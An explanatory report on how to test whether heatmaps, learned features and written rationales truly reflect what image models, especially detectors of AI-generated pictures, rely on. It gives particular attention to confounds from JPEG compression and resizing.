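# Testing whether explanations of image models are faithful, and whether image size, compression or dataset artefacts account for them

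## What it means for an explanation of an image model to be faithful

An explanation of an image model is a claim about which parts or properties of a picture led the model to its output. This claim can be wrong even when the model is accurate. Suppose a program separates photographs from AI-generated portraits almost perfectly, and a heatmap of what it responds to highlights the faces. If every photograph in its training data was a JPEG and every generated portrait was a PNG, a lossless format, the program may have learned to recognise JPEG compression rather than anything odd about generated faces. Compression leaves marks throughout a picture, including on the faces, so the heatmap could highlight the faces in either case.

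The heatmap in this example is imaginary, but the mismatch in the files is common. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six datasets that researchers use to train and test such programs. The generated pictures were PNG files in all six. The real ones were JPEG files in five, and in the sixth most were JPEG files that someone had re-saved as PNG.

A classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of several classes, usually by computing a score. In this report, a detector is a classifier for AI-generated pictures. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, which Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, read as the predicted probability that the picture is AI-generated. A network's activations are the numbers it computes between the pixels and the score. Many detectors start from an encoder, which is a network, already trained on a large collection of pictures,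 that turns each new picture into a list of numbers called its embedding. UnivFD, one of the detectors that Ricker and colleagues examine, is a single linear layer, in effect a weighted sum, on top of embeddings from the encoder CLIP.

An attribution map is a heatmap that gives each pixel or region a score for its contribution to the model's output. A named-feature explanation attributes the output to a property, given either in words, such as "relies on stripes", or as a direction in the model's activations.

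### Three claims about one feature

The claim that a detector "picks up on" compression could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the detector's activations contain information about compression, that changing the compression changes its score, or that compression carries information about whether the image is AI-generated.

To find out whether a model's activations contain information about a property, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

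Information can also be present in a network before the network has learned any task that could require it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained probes on networks that still had their random starting weights. When each picture showed a coloured, textured shape, the probes identified the colour perfectly from the upper layers of two standard architectures. In a second set of pictures, many copies of a small letter made up one large letter. Probes on one of the networks identified either letter correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance.

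Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested both whether information is present in a model's activations and whether it affects the model's answer. They trained a vision transformer to count black blocks in artificial pictures. This kind of network cuts a picture into square patches, keeps a list of numbers (a token) for each patch, and gives its answer from one extra summary token. They ran probes on the tokens. They also took a token's activations at one layer from a picture with two blocks, inserted them at the same place while the model processed a picture with one block, and checked whether the answer changed from 1 to 2.

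In the final layers, probes could read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those patches did nothing to the answer. The middle layers gave the reverse. There the probes recovered the count from the object patches only poorly, and swapping them flipped the answer, even when the swapped patch showed an object that was in both pictures. This is one small model on toy pictures, and Huang and Chang call their own account of the mechanism preliminary. But a counterexample is all that the point requires. (In a strict sense a change in the picture can only reach the output by way of the activations, so a feature with an effect must leave some mark in them somewhere. It need not leave a mark that a simple probe can read at the layer where somebody looks.)

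Whether a feature carries information about the true label depends only on the data, not on any trained model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines two sets of features, those that influence the model's decision and those with a statistical relation to the label. The sets can differ because a model may use suppressors, which are features that have no statistical relation to the label by themselves but help the model remove noise from features that do.

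The arithmetic is short. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) has the simplest version, with two inputs:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

Here $s$ is the signal that determines the label and $d$ is a disturbance unrelated to it. For example, let $x_1$ be the brightness of an object in front of a wall, $x_2$ the brightness of the wall, and $d$ the light from a lamp. (Real light does not simply add, but this does not affect the argument.) The wall's brightness alone is useless for classifying the object. A model can recover $s$ exactly by subtracting the wall's brightness from the object's, which gives the two weights equal size and opposite signs. Anyone who interprets the size of a weight as importance will conclude that the wall matters as much as the object.

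A feature can also be informative about the class and have no effect on a network's output. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Either shape or position was enough to identify the class. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the class, so shape had been informative but had not affected the output. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, could not have relied on position. For such a network, position would be the informative feature with no effect.

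The table gives an idealised case in which each claim holds alone.

| Feature | A probe can read it from the last activations | Changing it in the input changes the output | It carries information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, in a shape classifier whose last layer gives colour zero weight | Yes | No | No |
| Brightness of the wall, once the model has subtracted it | No | Yes | No |
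| Position of the star or moon, in a network built to ignore position | No | No | Yes |

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the extent that the features it names are the ones that change the model's output when altered. For example, a heatmap that highlights only faces is unfaithful if a detector's score changes with the image's compression but not with the faces. The heatmap is still a poor account of the model if the faces have a small effect and compression has a much larger one, because it leaves out the compression.

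An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual source for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. It is about language models, but the distinction does not depend on text. Its worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

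Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model, since if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether an explanation helps people at their work does not test its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better with it than without it, because the sensible-looking explanations would accompany the correct answers, even though every explanation would be false. They also warn against checking explanations against the correct answer to the task, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, and a faithful map of a misclassified picture may well highlight something absurd.

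Their own definition of faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, is broader than the one about effects. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to say what a reasoning process is, or when two of them are the same. Under the narrower definition, the same explanation would count as faithful for two networks that respond identically to every possible change, even if they compute their answers differently inside. That is a real loss for someone who wants the mechanism, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a detector depends on compression.

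Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and think it is unproductive to keep refuting methods with single counterexamples. They would rather know how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

The effect of changing a feature also depends on whether the change is made in the scene or only in the image file. Suppose the object contributes 2 and the lamp 3, so the model computes 5 − 3 = 2. If we turn the lamp up to 6 and photograph the scene again, the model computes 8 − 6 = 2, and the output stays the same even though the wall is brighter. If we instead keep the first photograph and brighten only the wall to 6 in an image editor, the model computes 5 − 6 = −1. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make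 this point with an equivalent example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They add that tests which remove or scramble a feature in the input will always reward a method for highlighting a suppressor, because performance drops when the suppressor is disrupted.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not enough, and that no method should mark a feature as important unless the feature is statistically associated with the label. This requirement is sensible for a researcher looking for confounds or the causes of a disease. It concerns the data, though, and is compatible with the definition by effect. A map that marks the wall correctly shows how the model treats that file, but a reader would be wrong to infer from it that bright walls predict the class.

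### Confounds and shortcuts

A confound is a property associated with the label in the data that could account for the model's success in place of the intended feature. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, grass is a confound for "cow". Often the confound and the label have a common cause. In the opening example, the source of the picture determines both its label and its file format.

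A shortcut is a confound that the model has learned to use and that fails when its association with the label changes. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from the share of patients there who had it.

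Inspecting the data can reveal a confound, but only testing the model can show that it became a shortcut. The same mark can also have different roles. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, placed a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, it appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a confound. Models trained on that version used it as a shortcut, and their score fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

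In another version, the watermark appeared on half of the images in each class and was unrelated to the label. It could still act as a suppressor, since a model can use the part over the background to estimate what to subtract from the part over the animal. Inspecting the trained model alone does not always show what role a feature plays. Haufe and colleagues note that the same weights that cancel noise between related inputs would combine separate pieces of evidence if the inputs were independent.

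### How JPEG compression and resizing mark the pixels

Grass and watermarks are at least visible. Compression and resizing leave processing traces, patterns in the pixels that people mostly fail to notice.

JPEG saves space by discarding detail that the eye is unlikely to miss. It is named after the Joint Photographic Experts Group, which helped prepare the standard, CCITT's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-tone Still images* (1992). An encoder typically first separates brightness from colour, then stores the colour at lower resolution, often half the width and half the height, because human vision is less sensitive to fine differences in colour. Reducing the colour resolution is called chroma subsampling. The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. This rewriting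 loses practically nothing, because the 64 amplitudes, or frequency coefficients, describe the block completely.

The main loss comes with the rounding. The program divides each coefficient $c$ by a step size $q$ and keeps only the nearest whole number, so that the decoder can recover no more than

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

With a step of 16, a coefficient of 37 is decoded as 32, and a coefficient of 7 as 0. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, many of which vanish. The JPEG quality factor, usually set from 1 to 100, controls the size of the steps, and a lower quality means larger steps and more loss.

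When a program opens the file, it converts this data back into ordinary pixels, but traces of the compression remain. The coefficients of each block cluster near multiples of the step size, whereas those of an uncompressed photograph would be spread out. Because the encoder rounded each block separately, the tones do not quite match at the borders, which leaves a faint grid with a line every eight pixels. The colours are also a little too smooth. Saving the picture again as a PNG preserves these flaws exactly, so two sets of files can have the same extension but different compression histories.

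Resizing works by interpolation, which computes each new pixel from nearby old ones, commonly as a weighted average. For example, roughly doubling the length of a row with the values 10, 20, 40 gives 10, 15, 20, 30, 40. Every second value is exactly the mean of its neighbours, a regularity that an untouched photograph doesn't have. Shrinking also leaves marks. Averaging blurs fine detail, while merely skipping pixels can turn fine stripes into broad false ones. The pattern depends on the ratio between the old and new sizes.

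That dependence matters because many models resize every picture before processing it. Grommelt and colleagues give the example of a detector that resizes all its inputs to 224 by 224 pixels. Typical real photographs in the dataset GenImage measure around 450 by 450, so they shrink to about half their width, while the 256 by 256 pictures from the generator GLIDE lose an eighth of theirs. The detector therefore receives real and generated images that have the same dimensions but have been through different amounts of interpolation.

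A model that recognises cows should give the same answer whether or not the photograph has been compressed. This is harder for a detector of generated images. Ricker and colleagues explain that generated pictures now look so much like real ones that a detector has to rely on faint, low-level patterns, which compression and resizing also affect. Grommelt and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models, the type behind most current image generators, reproduced the processing traces of their training pictures, so a generated picture can also show something close to JPEG artefacts without having been compressed.

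## Turning an explanation into a claim that a test can refute

Testing an explanation means changing the feature it names and comparing the result with a prediction. Few explanations, whether heatmaps or written reasons, include a prediction, so the tester has to derive one from how the method works. Two heatmaps that look alike can therefore imply quite different experiments if different methods produced them.

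### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a grid often has only 7 by 7 cells. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, apply the method to networks with a single output score $y$. They first compute the gradient of the score with respect to every cell, meaning how fast the score changes as the value in that cell increases. Averaging the gradients over each feature map gives one weight per map. They then add up the maps using these weights and stretch the result to the size of the picture by interpolation. With $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ and $Z$ for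 the number of cells:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}$$

The result is exact in one common design, where the network averages each feature map over its cells, multiplies the averages by fixed weights $w_k$ and adds a constant $b$. Every gradient in map $k$ then equals $w_k/Z$, and the values $L_{ij}$ add up to $y - b$, so each value is its cell's share of the score. If more nonlinear layers come before the output, the gradient is only the slope at the current picture, and the averaging discards any difference in slope between cells.

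The resulting claim is only that reducing all the activations in cell $(i,j)$ by 1% lowers the score by about 1% of $L_{ij}$. Each cell's activations depend on a much larger part of the picture than the square that the heatmap colours in, so claiming that the pixels in that square matter goes further and needs an experiment on the pixels. Re Depaolini and Hasson add that Grad-CAM can give weight to channels that carry information useful for almost any picture.

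### Masking

Masking works directly on the pixels. Re Depaolini and Hasson set a square of $s$ by $s$ pixels to zero, run the model again and record the drop in its score $f$:

$$\Delta_s(p) = f(I) - f(I \text{ with the square around pixel } p \text{ set to zero})$$

They repeat this at every pixel, for squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide, and average the three drops.

A masking map is already close to a testable claim, because each number records how much the score fell when a particular square was replaced with a particular fill. The choice of fill makes that drop hard to interpret. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, point out that zero need not mean black, since the masking comes after the step that rescales the colours for the model, and that virtually every picture masked in this way is unlike the training data. The score may have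 dropped because the model lost what was in the square, or because it received a kind of flat patch that was absent from its training data. The claim therefore has to include the fill, and repeating the test with another fill is an easy way to check whether the result depends on it.

Kelly and colleagues look for a set of pixels that is enough by itself for the model to give the original class, whereas hiding one patch tests whether the model needs that patch. Their program cuts the picture into four parts, covers the parts in every combination, and checks which combinations keep the original class. It divides the successful parts further and repeats the search from new random cuts, 20 times by default, then ranks the pixels by how much they contributed. It adds pixels to a blank picture in that order until the model gives the original class again. On average, this took about 5% of the picture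 for one ConvNext model and about 24% for the Inception models.

The resulting claim is that these pixels, with every other pixel set to the fill value, produce the same class. This can be true even if masking the same pixels causes no drop, because an image may contain several sufficient sets of pixels, and a model that loses one can use another.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides many regions at once and fits a simple formula to the results. It begins by dividing the picture into superpixels, compact regions of similar colour and texture. Each test version of the picture has a list of ones and zeros, $z$, where $z_k = 1$ means that region $k$ is visible and $z_k = 0$ means that a plain colour covers it. Re Depaolini and Hasson use up to 150 regions and 1,200 random versions per picture. They keep each region with probability 0.7 and cover the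 others with the picture's mean colour. They then fit a linear formula $g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k z_k$ to the model's scores by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_k \beta_k^2$$

Here $x_z$ is the masked picture, and the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger when less of the picture is hidden. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients $\beta_k$ from growing too large. The heatmap shows these coefficients.

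In words, the claim is that hiding region $k$ lowers the score by about $\beta_k$, whichever other regions are hidden. It says something about the model only if the formula reproduces the model's scores, which the weighted R-squared measures:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(x_z) - g(z))^2}{\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(x_z) - \bar f)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the weighted mean score. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. Re Depaolini and Hasson make the fit a condition for reading the map at all: if it is poor, the coefficients do not count as an explanation.

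For example, dividing a portrait into face, hair, clothes and wall gives 16 possible versions, because each region can be shown or hidden. If every version has the same weight and $\lambda$ is zero, each region's coefficient is the mean score over the eight versions that show it minus the mean over the eight that hide it.

Detector A starts at 0.1 and adds 0.5 for the face, 0.2 for the hair and 0.1 for the clothes. Detector B responds to a processing trace present in every region. It outputs 0.9 if any region is visible and 0.1 if all four are hidden. Both detectors output 0.9 for the whole portrait.

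| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Hair | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Clothes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wall | 0 | 0.1 |
| R-squared | 1 | 0.27 |

For B, the eight versions that show the face average 0.9 and the eight that hide it average 0.8, so the face's coefficient is 0.1. The squared deviations of B's scores from their mean add up to 0.60, of which the fit accounts for 0.16. With an intercept of 0.65, the formula gives 1.05 for the whole portrait and 0.65 for the blank one, where the true scores are 0.9 and 0.1. It also predicts that hiding only the face lowers the score by 0.1, but B's score does not change.

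With 150 regions, B would be even harder to explain. About 105 regions stay visible in a typical version, so B would give 0.9 almost every time. All the coefficients would then be zero, even though B's score depends entirely on the trace.

### A heatmap shows where, not what

Detector B has the problem that matters most for compression and size. Both affect every pixel, so no single region can represent them, and a map may still highlight the face if their traces are stronger in finely detailed areas. Hiding the face doesn't show whether the detector relies on the face or on the traces there, because it removes both.

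*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) similarly objects that heatmaps for deepfake detectors are of limited use because people may be unable to perceive the artefacts they highlight. It proposes counterfactual examples instead, which are altered versions of a picture that would have received a different verdict. These show what would change the verdict, but they can also contain changes that nobody can see, and a person comparing the altered picture with the original will attribute the different verdict to the visible changes.

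The test can separate the face from the compression only by changing one and leaving the other alone, so the explanation must name a property.

### Directions and features inside the network

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, start from a property that the researcher chooses, such as stripes. The researcher collects pictures with stripes and random pictures without them, and trains a linear probe to tell the two groups apart from the network's activations at one layer. The vector $v$ at right angles to the probe's boundary points towards "stripes". For a new picture with activations $a$, the quantity of interest is

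$$S = \nabla_a y \cdot v$$

which is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move along $v$. The usual summary is the share of pictures in a class for which $S$ is positive. A share of 0.9 for zebras amounts to the claim that a small step along $v$ raises the zebra score for 90% of zebra pictures.

Whether $v$ represents stripes depends on how the two groups of pictures differ. If the striped pictures came from a website that serves JPEG files and the random pictures were PNG files, $v$ may point partly towards compression. Calling $v$ "stripes" is a second claim, which needs its own test on pictures that differ only in whether they have stripes.

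Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a much longer list $h$ in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from that list. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses them on text, gives the standard form:

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

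The function $\sigma$ often just sets negative values to zero. One term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises poor reconstruction and the other penalises non-zero entries of $h$. Each entry of $h$ is a feature, and researchers usually name it by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

"Feature 512 is stripes, and the model relies on it" again combines two claims: that the feature is active when, and only when, stripes are present, and that raising or lowering the feature's value, then passing the decoded activations on through the network, changes the output. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies the encoders CLIP and DINOv2, accordingly treats features as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on the layers of a deepfake detector and reports how many features are active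 and how often. These counts describe how compactly a layer stores information but don't show which features affect the detector's verdict.

The second claim often fails. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that only 10–15% of neurons and features could steer the model's output by their measure, although the autoencoders still provided thousands more steerable features than the original network. The quality of the fit also matters, as it does in LIME. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that features can become unreliable when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations poorly, and its method stops using them then.

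### Agents that form and test hypotheses

A person has to think of stripes before testing for them. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) instead use a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to think of attributes to test and to write and run short Python experiments on a vision model. Their system, SAIA, has six tools, which obtain the vision model's score for any picture, retrieve the highest-scoring pictures from a fixed dataset, generate pictures from text, edit existing pictures, summarise in words what a set of pictures has in common, and display results in a log.

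SAIA starts with a target such as "teddy bear", proposes attributes that might raise or lower the score, and tests them until it reaches a conclusion. A separate copy of the language model then writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for pictures that should score low. All twenty contain the target. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA receives the results and begins another round. In one run, it first concluded that a model gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. The highest scores came from pictures of a child playing with the bear, so it revised the hypothesis. Li and colleagues allow up to ten rounds, though most runs stop after two to four.

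To find out whether the conclusions are right, they built 130 models with a known reliance, of 18 types that include colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with an attribute detector. A "bird that needs a beach" model passes on the bird score when it finds a beach and reduces it otherwise. A number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reliance, and Li and colleagues report 0.9 as strong and 0.5 as weak. (They define $\alpha$ as the factor that multiplies the score when the attribute is missing. That would make 0.9 the weaker reliance, so the definition and the labels can't both be right.)

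Their main measure is how often a description correctly predicts whether a newly generated picture will score high or low. On this measure, SAIA improved over the rounds and beat three alternatives: describing the highest-scoring dataset pictures without any experiments, an earlier agent called MAIA with the same tools but no self-evaluation, and the best of ten MAIA-style runs. However, SAIA uses a very similar measure to revise its own hypotheses, which gives it an advantage. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 chose which of two descriptions better matched the known reliance. It preferred SAIA's between 59% and 62% of the time in the strong setting, a real but modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no preference.

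Li and colleagues built ten more models that each relied on two attributes. When a model needed both, SAIA found both in four of five cases. When either was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding one. For example, it concluded that a detector that responded to wooden benches or to beaches was responding to traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. SAIA also did worse when a model relied on an attribute that runs against stereotype, such as an apron detector that scores aprons higher on men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's biases limit which hypotheses it tests.

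To check how far the picture generator could mislead SAIA, they replaced half of the generation prompts with empty text. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials.

On existing models, SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Li and colleagues then compared real photographs with and without each attribute. The pedestrian score averaged 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without, a larger gap than in the generated pictures (0.54 against 0.33). CLIP's wine glass score averaged 0.27 with the attribute and 0.21 without in generated pictures, but 0.21 and 0.20 in real ones. The real photographs also differ in more than the attribute. A pedestrian on a crosswalk, for example, may be closer to the camera or less hidden by cars.

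SAIA is unlikely to discover that a model relies on compression. Its instructions mention image quality as a possible bias, but they allow only the provided functions, none of which saves a file at a chosen JPEG quality. Testing a detector of generated images poses a further problem, because every image SAIA generates is fake.

### Written reasons for calling a picture fake

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and write text, can be asked for their reasons. The answer names a feature in plain words that a test could examine, but how the answer relates to the verdict depends on the system. In *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection* (2026), the model that writes the explanation receives a prompt for either visible signs of synthesis or cues that support authenticity, depending on the decision. Such a model can produce reasons for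 either verdict, so its text can't be taken as a record of how the verdict came about.

Training can also improve the reasons with little effect on the verdicts. When *Omni-Fake* (2026) removed the rewards for good explanations from a detector's training, the explanations became much worse by its automatic score, but detection barely changed. Writing reasons can still affect the answer. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) finds signs that training a model to write its reasons before its answer changes how it decides, though it doesn't establish the mechanism. In *Mirage* (2025), requiring a model to give reasoning and a list of artefacts along with its label lowered its accuracy. Neither result shows that the reasons identify what in the picture the answer depends on.

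Many of the reasons that models give are too vague to test. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) collected reasons from people and models that judged whether pictures were real. When GPT-5.1 called a picture real, 96% of its reasons used stock phrases such as "textures look natural", compared with 14% of people's. Nobody can edit "natural textures" out of a photograph in a controlled way. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) found similarly vague phrases in the explanations from two detectors, FakeVLM and FakeReasoning. A third system, LEGION, described at least one artefact in every picture, including the real ones.

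Compression is also missing from the examples that such models may learn from. The instructions for writing example explanations of fakes in *XPlainVerse* (2026) require visible evidence for every claim and suggest warped hands, seams and wrong shadows. A model trained to match these explanations would probably not learn to mention an invisible processing trace, even if its verdict depended on one. *Mirage* reports that the justifications for correctly detected fakes were largely consistent with human reasoning, but this is evidence that the justifications are plausible, not that they are faithful.

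A direct test edits the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes one object, such as a backpack, and asks the same question about both versions. With $p_k$ and $p'_k$ for the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the edit, the change is

$$T = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

which runs from 0 to 1. The measure of faithfulness is the correlation between $T$ and whether either explanation mentions the object. Across eight models, explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal changed the answer a great deal, and mentioned objects that made little difference. Reasons given after the answer matched the changes better than reasoning written before it. A simpler pass-or-fail version, which looks only at whether the top answer changed, gave nearly everyone high marks, because a model can't fail on a picture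 where its answer stays the same.

In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) edit the image feature that a model's explanation cites, then repeat the question. For example, if the explanation for recognising a stop sign is its octagonal shape, they change the shape. The model passes if both its new answer and its new explanation fit the edited picture. The answer may stay the same if other cues still support it, but the explanation must not still cite the octagon. Six models released in 2024 and 2025 passed between 44% and 60% of the time.

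These figures depend on the language model that picks out the cited features, writes the edits and judges the results. Replacing that language model lowered the best model's score from about 0.60 to about 0.54. The score fell further, from 0.67 to 0.56, in the first version of the test, which Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) describe in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. They also warn that a pass shows only that these edits revealed no inconsistency.

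Both tests use general questions about pictures, so they don't measure how faithful a model's explanation is when it calls a picture fake. I expect explanations to be less faithful in that case.

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) found that models rarely mention subtle biases in the image but mention explicit ones in the text more often. Compression is among the subtlest cues in an image.

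### Every edit needs a control with unchanged content

These tests are harder to apply to fake detection than they look. The tester repairs the artefact named in the model's explanation and runs the model again, but the repair tool is usually a generative model, which leaves traces of its own.

Many image-editing tools use latent diffusion. An autoencoder reduces the whole picture to a compact code, the diffusion model changes the part of the code that belongs to the chosen region, and a decoder then redraws every pixel, including those far from the edit. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) passed unedited real photographs through the autoencoder, and a detector flagged 91% of them as fake. Replacing all the generated content in edited pictures with real content changed the rate by only about one percentage point.

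They also put the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region, which left the generated content untouched. The same detector's accuracy fell from 94% to 55%, close to guessing. The accuracy of two commercial services fell from over 90% to about 55%. Every version went through the same JPEG saving step, so file format can't explain the difference.

An edit therefore needs a control: a copy that goes through the same pipeline with its content unchanged. Write $E(x)$ for the edited picture and $E_0(x)$ for this copy. The score shift, meaning the score after the change minus the score before it, splits into two parts:

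$$f(E(x)) - f(x) = \bigl[f(E(x)) - f(E_0(x))\bigr] + \bigl[f(E_0(x)) - f(x)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of the pipeline. If a photograph scores 0.05, its edited version 0.90 and the control 0.88, the content accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.85 increase, and the pipeline accounts for the other 0.83.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* includes an unchanged-content control, in which the same editor is told to preserve the picture. Removing an object changed the answers more than this control did. Ding and colleagues check that an edit stayed local by requiring visible change in more than 10% of the target region and less than 30% of the rest. This catches clumsy edits but can miss a faint change across the whole picture. Li and colleagues describe no unchanged-content control for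 SAIA's edits, although the two groups of pictures in its self-evaluation come from the same generator.

If the control already scores 0.98, the edit can barely raise the score, so a cruder tool, such as copying and pasting pixels, makes a better experiment.

### A template for the claim

A claim is ready to test once it specifies the model, the feature, the change, the predicted effect and the rival features to hold fixed. Suppose a vision-language model labels a set of generated portraits fake "because the earrings do not match", and a heatmap for a separate detector highlights the ears. The claim about the detector could read:

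| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | One detector with fixed weights, including the way it resizes its input |
| Feature | Mismatched earrings |
| Change | Paste a mirror image of the left earring over the right one, without scaling or rotating it, in 100 generated portraits that were never compressed |
| Predicted change in output | The average score for "AI-generated" is at least 0.2 lower than for the control |
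| Rival features held fixed | Picture size, file format, compression, the rest of the face, and the seam around the pasted earring |

The control is the same portrait with a different mismatched earring pasted in the same place. Pasting the original earring back onto itself would leave no seam, so it would not control for the pasting. If the average drop is clearly smaller than 0.2, the claim is false for this detector and these portraits, however brightly the heatmap highlights the ears. The researcher has to choose the threshold before running the test, because almost any edit changes a score a little.

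## Testing a heatmap by removing parts of the picture

A heatmap ranks the parts of a picture. If the ranking is right, covering the top-ranked parts should change the model's score more than covering the bottom-ranked ones. The deletion test covers the parts in order, from highest-ranked to lowest, and records the score after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the parts in the same order. Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced both tests in 2018, and researchers still use them. *READ* (2026), which explains video models, runs both at 14 levels, from one sixteenth of the input to fourteen sixteenths.

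The area under the curve summarises each test in one number, which lies between 0 and 1 if the score is a probability. As *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) explains, a good map should have a deletion area near 0, because the score falls early, and an insertion area near 1, because the score recovers early.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector gives a generated portrait a score of 0.9 and a blank picture 0.1. The portrait has five regions of equal size. The face adds 0.4 to the score, the hair 0.2, the clothes 0.1, the left wall 0.1 and the right wall nothing. A good map ranks the regions in that order, and a bad map ranks them in reverse. The random row is the average over all 120 possible orders, so each step in that row lowers the score by 0.8/5 = 0.16.

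| Regions covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good map | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Random ranking | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Bad map | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

With $K$ steps and scores $f_0$ to $f_K$, the area is

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{f_0+f_K}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} f_k\right)$$

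For the good map, this gives (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/5 = 0.32.

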